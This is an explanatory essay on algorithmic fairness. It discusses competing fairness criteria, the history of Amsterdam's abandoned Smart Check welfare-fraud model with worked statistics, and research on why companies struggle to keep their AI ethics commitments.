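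A more direct argument for equal error rates is that the people wrongly flagged bear the heaviest burden. Officials care how often flags are right because wrong ones waste effort, but a harmless person who is jailed loses their freedom. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and neglect those of disadvantaged groups.

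But defendants are not the only people affected. Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to count all the harms and benefits to a racial minority, including those to people who would otherwise be victims of crime. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so releasing more Black defendants could harm other Black people. Hellman rejects this approach because she thinks the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the algorithm scores. Neighbours who fear being attacked might disagree with her, even if defendants would probably agree.

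### The case for demographic parity

Calibration and equal error rates both rely on recorded outcomes, which uneven policing can distort. If two groups really offend equally often, flagging the same share of each would be closer to the truth than following the arrest data.

Even accurate records can reflect injustice. Hellman gives the example of Black people who left school early because their schools were worse. If leaving school early predicts reoffending, an algorithm that uses this information treats them worse now because they were mistreated in the past. Hellman concludes that courts should hesitate to use such data. Someone could extend her argument to say that a difference caused by injustice should not affect what share of each group goes to jail, which is what demographic parity requires.

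Hedden, like Hardt and colleagues, objects that even a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity. This objection is less persuasive when the complaint is that nobody has accurate records. A more practical problem is that demographic parity assumes the right gap between groups is zero, which arrest data can't confirm. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit there is no easy solution, but they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe bias affects those arrests less.

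The argument from injustice supports the opposite conclusion when being flagged gets a person help. If discrimination has made one group sicker, giving both groups the same number of places in a care programme would leave more of that group's needs unmet.

### How the answer depends on what a flag does

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a system can need calibration to be fair in one use but not in another. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination and apply this definition to two invented cases, where it means making one social group worse off than another.

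In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of liking a film is p, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are accurate, but the service gives men misleading ones, so Bob watches films he probably won't like and misses others he would have enjoyed.

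Equal error rates wouldn't necessarily protect Bob. Suppose men and women choose the wrong film equally often, but the men's mistakes involve films they had a 10% chance of liking, while the women's involve films they had a 40% chance of liking. The average loss per mistake is 0.8 for the men and 0.2 for the women. Loi and Heitz conclude that a lack of calibration is usually discriminatory in cases like this, where people rely on scores to make choices for themselves.

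Their second case is a judge who sees only the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to be kept in prison, the two groups suffer equally on average, so by this definition neither suffers discrimination. This is true even if the labels are not calibrated, meaning that "high risk" implies a different chance of reoffending for each sex.

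Loi and Heitz note that the result depends on whose harm the judge averages. In the invented system with equalised error rates, 20% of the people without the outcome are wrongly flagged in each group, which is 100 of the 1,000 people in Group A and 160 of the 1,000 in Group B. Group B therefore suffers more harm per member. Equalising harm across all members would require raising Group A's false positive rate to 32%. ProPublica would be unlikely to welcome this, because it would mean wrongly jailing a larger share of the harmless people in the group with more arrests.

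The original version of the invented system, with false positive rates of 20% in Group A and 5% in Group B, shows how much the use of a flag matters.

If a flag means detention before trial, harmless people in Group A are four times as likely to go to jail. The case for equal false positive rates is strongest here, because each false positive means jailing a harmless person. Long would still want a single threshold, unless detention harms one group more. He thinks it may well harm Black defendants and their communities more, which could justify a higher threshold for them regardless of base rates.

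If a flag brings an offer of extra medical help, the gap in false positives matters much less, because a healthy patient can turn down an unnecessary appointment. The serious mistake is missing someone who is ill, and the system does that equally often in both groups. Equalising the false positive rates could do harm, since the hospital would have to offer the programme to more healthy people in Group B or make it harder for Group A, which has more illness, to enter. Long makes the same point with an imaginary cash payment for defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

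If a doctor uses the score to choose a treatment, calibration matters most. The doctor is in much the same position as Ann and Bob, except that the patient benefits. Suppose a score of 0.3 means a 20% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another. If a treatment is worthwhile only above a 25% risk, a doctor who trusted the score would treat patients in the first group unnecessarily. If it is worthwhile only above 35%, the doctor would wrongly withhold it from patients in the second group. The score must also predict the right thing. The health-care algorithm failed in this respect because it was calibrated for cost but not for illness.

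### Should anyone start with a criterion?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think designers should start with the consequences. Designers would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose a threshold by weighing the harms and benefits, and treat people with similar risks alike. Accurate estimates sometimes require information that many people would prefer to leave out. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women because a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

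They allow exceptions where decisions have wider effects. A bank might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by setting different lending standards for different groups, and a college might admit students at different thresholds because everyone benefits from a diverse class. Kasy would go further and have researchers study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between groups and within them.

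Hedden suggests looking beyond the algorithm. He gives the analogy of a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks it would be better to cut those drivers' taxes than to exempt them from the charge. Similarly, a government could leave accurate risk scores alone and reform the justice system, pay reparations, or change how courts use the scores. Long thinks the fairest course is often to abolish a procedure, and that this is probably true of most pre-trial detention.

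These remedies could help far more people than a change of formula, but the people who build and use the software often can't carry them out. A company that sells a tool to the police has no control over taxes, as Hedden acknowledges. A judge with a bail hearing tomorrow needs some threshold, even if the law ought to be different. Hedden also accepts that designers sometimes have good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm when using it does unavoidable harm.

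### What the public prefers

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes several earlier studies of which kind of fairness the public prefers, and the answers vary with the decision. For bail, people preferred equal false positive rates across groups. For predicting child maltreatment, they wanted both false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. For loans, they favoured decisions that took account of how likely each applicant was to repay.

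Srivastava (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found instead that demographic parity best matched people's views in two scenarios, even after the researchers had explained the more complicated definitions. When online workers in *Statistical Equity* (2020) compared parity with a form of fairness closer to affirmative action, they strongly preferred the second in two of the four scenarios.

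People also disagree about the same decision. When participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) discussed loans, some thought only well-qualified applicants mattered, and one said, "I will not consider the fairness among bad people." Others rejected a criterion because it left out less-qualified applicants. A public body could use such studies to learn which choices it will have to explain, but they don't give it a single criterion to adopt. Even a clear majority might overlook the people most likely to be wrongly flagged.

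### Who has to make the choice

Most of these writers agree that someone has to make a value judgement and defend it. Calculations can show what a court would give up to meet each criterion, but not how many harmless people it should jail to prevent a crime. Long and Hedden dispute part of this. They think philosophical argument can show that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, so a court does not become less fair by giving them up for calibration. But Long still needs a threshold, and he says setting one depends on values.

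Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, thinks people should ask what they are willing to assume about the causes behind the data instead of searching for the right criterion, because two different causal explanations can produce identical statistics and still call for different verdicts. If a college admits a smaller share of women than men, it may be marking women down, which is discrimination, or more women may be applying to its most competitive courses. That might not be discrimination, though someone would still have to decide whether the college should do anything about it.

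## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare fraud model?

Amsterdam's welfare department had to choose one fairness criterion for a working system, and it gave reasons for its choice. From 2019 it developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model, found it biased, corrected it, tried it on real applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November. It let journalists examine the code, and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, analysed the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the people and decisions involved.

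### Aims, safeguards and an objection

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave Guo and colleagues.

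The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators, find problems in a larger share of those cases, avoid bias and outperform the caseworkers. One internal document projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

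Officials knew about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and took many precautions. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes three human checks, in which one employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The City of Amsterdam also issued guidance on bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which warned that a model could discriminate against individuals or minorities.

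City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded by removing some variables, including age, but continued with the project. The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin.

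The welfare recipients could therefore influence the model's design but not whether the city built it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He may have been right, but the council's complaint about proportionality would have applied even to an unbiased model.

### Fifteen features and a threshold of 0.56

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous welfare claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

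The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The training data therefore covered people someone already had reason to suspect, but the model would have to screen every applicant.

The labels were also unreliable. City officials admitted to Lighthouse Reports that labelling involved subjective interpretation. Amnesty International (2026) argues that this is a general problem with predicting welfare fraud. A bank can ask a customer whether a card payment was genuine, but a welfare office has to find out whether someone lied or made an honest mistake, which can take years. Authorities often treat mistakes as a proxy for fraud. Smart Check avoided part of this problem by predicting whether a case deserved investigation, not whether the applicant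 was dishonest, but the target still depended on what caseworkers considered worth investigating.

### Which group did the first model treat worse?

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows of the table below for the original model. The other two follow from them.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
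| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Implied base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
| Implied false negative rate | about 56% | about 41% |

Dividing the share of a whole group that was wrongly flagged by the group's false positive rate gives the share whose applications did not need investigating. This is 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70/25.86) and 40% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68/43.88). The base rates, meaning the shares whose applications did need investigating, are therefore 47% and 60%.

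The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of all Dutch applicants. Since 47% had applications worth investigating, it missed about 56% of those cases. Among non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flagged 35.36%, and 60% had applications worth investigating, so it missed about 41% of those cases.

Non-Dutch applicants whose applications had nothing wrong with them were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants in the same position. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so an investigator could complain that the model flagged Dutch people too readily. The model also had a higher false negative rate for Dutch applicants, meaning it missed a larger share of their faulty applications. Those applicants benefited if the main harm is an investigation, but were worse off if it is a debt that an early check would have prevented.

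### The criterion Amsterdam chose

The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so every group should face them at the same rate. They rejected equalising the error rate among flagged people because they thought it focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups.

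The criterion is also fairly easy to check, because the city needs only the size of each group and the results of investigating flagged people. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications.

The city's criterion is weak because it averages the harm over the whole group, a choice that Loi and Heitz showed can change whether a model counts as fair. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.70%, matching the Dutch one, while the base rates stayed the same. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had applications that didn't need investigating, so their false positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The city would have met its criterion, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done everything right would still have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant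 who had done the same.

### Reweighting the training data

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in what it called the pre-pilot. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

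The city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Guo and colleagues note that organisations rarely compare an algorithm with human decision-makers before introducing it. The comparison gave the city a realistic standard for judging the model, which at first was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

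The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. They gave less weight to the other two groups. The invented figures below show how this works.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
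|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases deserved investigation; after weighting, the rate was 50% for both groups. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat a feature as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The developers needed people's nationalities to set the weights, but the model never used them.

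Reweighting achieved its main purpose. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the bias against men remained because the developers hadn't tried to correct it.

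Reweighting also widened a disparity for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Changing the weights affects what a model learns from every feature, so some features that became more important may have been common among parents. The city told Guo and colleagues that its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about a similar problem. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. His example can't be checked against the published data, which cover nationality and gender separately.

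### The 2023 pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, though the city's own accounts put the start in April.

The bias reversed: the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was barely better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation.

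*Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If investigations increased and the share that found problems hardly changed, the number of false positives must have risen, so the two accounts conflict unless their figures measure different things. Lighthouse published its data and code, so its account is easier to check.

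The bias analysis may well have been inconclusive, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. As a hypothetical example, if the model had screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

De Koning and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve the model, but he admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

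### Does less bias on one measure always mean more on another?

Lighthouse Reports considered the results of reweighting mathematically inevitable, writing that when groups have different base rates, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition." This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which don't rule out shrinking every gap at once.

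Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the first model correctly flagged about 209 and missed 261 whose applications deserved investigation. Suppose better data had helped it find 31 of those 261 without adding any wrong flags. Suppose the city had also removed the flags from 14 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 7 of whom had been wrongly flagged.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | After the imagined changes |
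|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 14.0 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 16.3 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |

All five gaps shrink, although the base rates still differ. Finding those 31 people might have been difficult, but it was mathematically possible.

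Amsterdam's criterion can be met at the same time as two others, because the share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If the city had flagged 40% of each group and been wrong about 35% of those flagged in each, it would have wrongly flagged 14% of each group. The groups would have been equal on all three measures, but their false positive rates would still have differed, at about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others.

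Lighthouse Reports also describes trade-offs between different groups as unavoidable, citing what happened to parents. The theorems it relies on concern several fairness measures applied to the same groups, so they don't imply that treating migrants more fairly must harm parents. A developer who had checked for harm to parents might have found weights that avoided it.

### What else went wrong

The identity that links error rates to base rates explains much of the first model's behaviour. The odds that an application deserved investigation were 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. All else equal, their false positive rate would also have been 1.67 times as high, and the actual ratio was 1.70.

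But the base rates came from labelled cases, and the way caseworkers chose people to investigate could have created part of the difference. Suppose equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants have faulty applications, and caseworkers investigate Dutch people on weaker evidence. They might investigate 100 Dutch and 78 non-Dutch applicants and find problems with 47 in each group. The recorded base rates would be 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, and a model trained on those records would learn to flag non-Dutch applicants more often. Caseworkers' bias against Dutch people could therefore have biased the model against non-Dutch people. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits what the city found about its caseworkers.

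The pilot probably flagged so many people simply because the threshold was too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low because a much larger share of the training cases had deserved investigation. A score of 0.56 that is well calibrated on data where half the cases are worth investigating corresponds to a chance of only about 9% in a population where 7% are, provided the features are otherwise equally informative. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold.

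The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines how a model's fairness can break down after training if the groups' base rates change. But a fall in base rates alone would probably have biased Amsterdam's results against non-Dutch applicants. For example, a model could wrongly flag 13.70% of each group in the first model's data, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and those error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch ones. The pilot found more wrong flags among Dutch applicants, so something else must have changed.

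The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected the two groups unequally. Staff may have judged flagged cases differently once the consequences were real, or the difference may have been partly chance. The reweighting may also have depended on peculiarities of the old data. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that developers can meet a numerical requirement such as equal selection in countless ways, many of which don't serve its purpose. Amsterdam had met such a requirement without establishing why the model made more mistakes about some people.

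A better pilot could have narrowed down the explanations. Because the model fully replaced the old screening method, the city couldn't compare the model's bias with that of caseworkers during the same months. If the city had randomly assigned some applications to the old process, it could have seen whether caseworkers' results had changed too.

The journalists' analysis has limits. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so reporters sent tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The reporters had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse's methodology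 doesn't specify which dataset produced the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The base rates of 47% and 60% are much closer to those in the training data than to those among ordinary applications, so they shouldn't be read as rates of wrongdoing among Amsterdam's welfare applicants.

### Did the project fail, or did its safeguards work?

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the system "still failed" despite the city's efforts. It did fail as a tool for screening applications, because it was no better than caseworkers and nobody could show that it was fair. But the city had set out to test it and stopped when the results were bad. By contrast, many earlier Dutch systems ran for years before anyone outside government examined them.

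The impact assessments, expert approvals and choice of an explainable model didn't prevent the problems in the pilot, but comparing outcomes between groups revealed them. A politician who expected to have to defend the results then ended the project. The Participation Council had recommended the same decision 20 months earlier, without the expense or the needless investigations.

De Zwart thought the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI but was pursuing a bad idea, and suggested building an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who hadn't claimed it. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling because it believes data about people can never be neutral. A Dutch state commission has also called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Weerts thinks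 a careful system should be possible in some cases, but questions whether it would be worth the cost.

Smart Check alone can't show that a fair welfare model is impossible, because its threshold was badly set, its training data came from an unrepresentative group, and its pilot was short. But it shows that a city can spend years on precautions and still not know how its model will treat people until it tries the model on them. That is a good reason to ask beforehand whether the benefit is large enough.

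Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it returned decisions about applicants to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

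## Why do companies struggle to follow their own AI ethics commitments?

Amsterdam let journalists examine its code and results. Companies seldom do that, so outsiders learn how they apply their principles mostly by asking their employees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or oversee AI systems in companies. It found that ethics work has become better organised since 2019, but that companies still put releasing products first when the two conflict.

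The reviewers searched for peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 and read every one without help from generative AI. Interviews were the most common method, appearing in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide much more evidence about how practitioners see their jobs than about whether their efforts make any system fairer.

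Most participants were in the United States or Britain, although the review's figures conflict. One passage says that 130 of the 161 studies include American participants, while another gives the American share as 38% and the British share as 14%. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies examined predictive systems, such as those that score defendants and job applicants, so the findings may not apply to companies building generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

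### What has improved

Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In later studies, even people without an ethics role could usually explain why these things mattered. Some of the best evidence of this change comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people in their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Comparisons between separate surveys also suggest this, but they are less reliable because different people answered each time.

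Recent studies also describe engineers, designers and policy analysts whose whole job is ethics work, which used to depend on enthusiasts who did it alongside their other duties. Some companies have set up steering committees or made ethics checklists compulsory, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Fairness testing has also become more systematic. In the early studies, developers discovered bias by accident or raised it in casual conversation, and some companies told staff to deal with public scandals instead of looking for problems. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established testing procedures, and Deng and colleagues cite one study in which testing had become a habit for some developers. Some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what problem a system should solve. This is the right time to look, because the health-care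 algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied became biased when its developer chose cost as the target.

Routine testing should catch some disparities before a product is used. But the studies mostly record whether teams run tests, not how their systems affect the people being assessed. Researchers found organisations in finance, human resources and health care that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

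### Launch dates and product targets

More than 120 of the 161 studies, about three-quarters, report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. A study can report this problem after hearing about it from only some of its participants, so the figure is not the share of companies that have it. People who have run into obstacles may also be more eager to talk to researchers. Still, many different teams reported the same complaint in studies from 2019 to 2025, and they are unlikely to have all found unusually frustrated people.

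*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) shows that ethics can lose out even when nobody opposes it. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They approached more than 150, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who talked generally found product teams friendly and willing to help.

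Ethics staff struggled mainly with the timetable. Senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money available before each launch. Ethics staff often saw a model only after the team had trained it. If they found it worked badly for one group, the team might have to collect new data or relabel what it had, then retrain the model. Raising the same concern at the design stage could have changed the plan with little extra work. One former employee recalled product teams responding, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

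Product targets also make ethics commitments harder to keep. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and give each team smaller targets that contribute to it. Staff are more likely to win promotion by meeting those targets than by investigating an ethical concern. Suppose a change to a product would treat one group of users better but reduce the time people spend on it by 1%. The team would see the loss on its dashboard within days but might have no measure of the benefit.

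A doctoral student interning at a company of this kind had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it. He never saw such conclusive evidence. The company didn't ask for similar proof that the existing product was harmless, so the product stayed as it was.

Ethics staff have tried to respond with numbers of their own. When one introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. He often had no answer, because neither the law nor the company had set a required score. Another interviewee thought it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made fairness one of the North Star metrics. That would have got people's attention, but the company would first have had to choose between conflicting fairness criteria, and its engineers would then have had a reason to ignore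 whatever the chosen metric left out.

These pressures persist. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who described having to justify fairness work in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Their teams often started with good intentions that weakened during development. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but the accounts closely match those that Ali and colleagues heard.

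### Responsibility without authority

Ali and colleagues call the people they interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to win support for their work one colleague at a time. Their employers had made them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to delay a launch. One interviewee looked for the most influential person on each product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

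Her approach works well when the fairer product is also the better one. For example, speech recognition that understands more accents will please more customers. Her approach is less useful when fairness costs money, as it did for the imaginary lender in Reich and Vijaykumar's test.

Managers can also launch products without consulting ethics specialists. One director at a large technology company told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because products went through launch reviews and had launch metrics. He said ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.

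Ethics teams are also small. Deng and colleagues found many reports of severe understaffing, especially a shortage of designers and policy specialists, whose jobs are often insecure. Managers tend to assign engineers to build models first, which leaves few people to test them. The remaining staff take on work outside their roles, and many burn out. Start-ups have even fewer resources, and one that may run out of money within months is unlikely to delay its product for a bias assessment.

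Ethics staff rely heavily on personal relationships, so a reorganisation can undo much of their work. Technology companies reorganise often, partly because they constantly adjust their teams, just as they do their products. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier teams had tried. An informal agreement with a helpful manager usually ends when that manager moves, though a compulsory fairness review could survive the change.

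Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that tools built to combat human trafficking can be similarly fragile. One participant described tools that organisations had stopped using after the staff responsible for them left. Another team's screening tool for workers survived a change of institution because a partner organisation took responsibility for it.

That team also considered having the tool collect photographs to tell apart workers with similar names, which frontline staff supported. The developers decided that the photographs could put workers at too much risk and left them out. They could do this because they controlled the design and didn't have to persuade a product manager with a launch date to meet.

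Employees who lack such control may have to choose between staying quiet and risking their careers. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started the ethics programme at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and had no protection if he did. Several interviewees thought this pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work because they had experienced discrimination. A company can therefore drive away the employees most likely to notice when a product treats people like them unfairly.

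### Running every test in the toolkit

More than 120 studies report that practitioners lack the training to do AI ethics work well, even when it is their job. Users of fairness toolkits often do not understand how the metrics differ. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing which suited their model, then picked some of the results to argue that the model was fair.

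The conflict between fairness criteria makes this easy. The invented system with Groups A and B has equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, but unequal false positive rates and unequal shares flagged. A team that ran all four tests could truthfully report that the system had passed two of them, without mentioning that innocent people in Group A were more likely to be flagged. The team need not intend to deceive anyone. If nobody on it knows which test matters for the decision, it will tend to report the reassuring results, especially with a launch approaching.

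A team could largely prevent this by writing down which criterion it will use, and why, before it runs any tests. That takes some expertise, enough time, and a manager who will accept a bad result. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that tight deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias.

### What makes managers pay attention

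In the four reviewed studies that asked practitioners to compare ethical concerns, privacy consistently came first, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two. Deng and colleagues attribute this to privacy law. European practitioners often said they had first learned about these issues through the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Practitioners elsewhere also cite the risk of breaking the law when they ask for money or staff, because companies already have legal departments that take such risks seriously.

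Customers and investors can have a similar effect. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants, who worked on software that rates the risk of forced labour in companies' supply chains, said most companies didn't care about the issue until investors pressed them. But commercial pressure can lead companies to protect themselves rather than the people being harmed. Another participant pointed out that a company can reduce its own risk by avoiding suppliers suspected of using forced labour, which may do nothing for the workers there. Similarly, a bank worried about bad publicity might withdraw a biased lending model without offering loans to the people it had wrongly refused.

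In a Stanford University policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali and colleagues argue that regulation would strengthen the position of ethics staff, particularly if it came with financial penalties and better protection for whistleblowers. Many of Malone-Gawu's participants also wanted common standards. But Ali and colleagues warn that a law setting one numerical fairness threshold for every product could do harm, because no single metric suits every use.

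Companies can also respond to a law with paperwork and change little else. Deng and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the employers treated their workers the same as before. The new ethics committees and checklists could have just as little effect if nobody checks whether they influence decisions about products.

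### Are the principles only for show?

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to protect their reputation. A more serious version of the charge is that companies publish principles to deter regulation by persuading lawmakers that the industry can be trusted to govern itself.

There is reasonable evidence for the first version. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 that describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Another 2024 study found companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited their business. Some practitioners worry that their own assessments have become box-ticking exercises.

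The second version is plausible, since a company that expects a costly law has a reason to offer a voluntary alternative. But the interview studies are poor evidence for it. Researchers have mostly spoken to engineers, designers and ethics specialists, who may not know why their company published its principles. They have spoken much less to the executives and policy staff who would know. Companies can also have other motives. Google, for instance, wrote its principles after protests by its own employees.

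Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation for their findings. Their interviewees sometimes got products changed, although success depended heavily on whom they were dealing with. A company may publish principles largely for show and still employ people who take them seriously.

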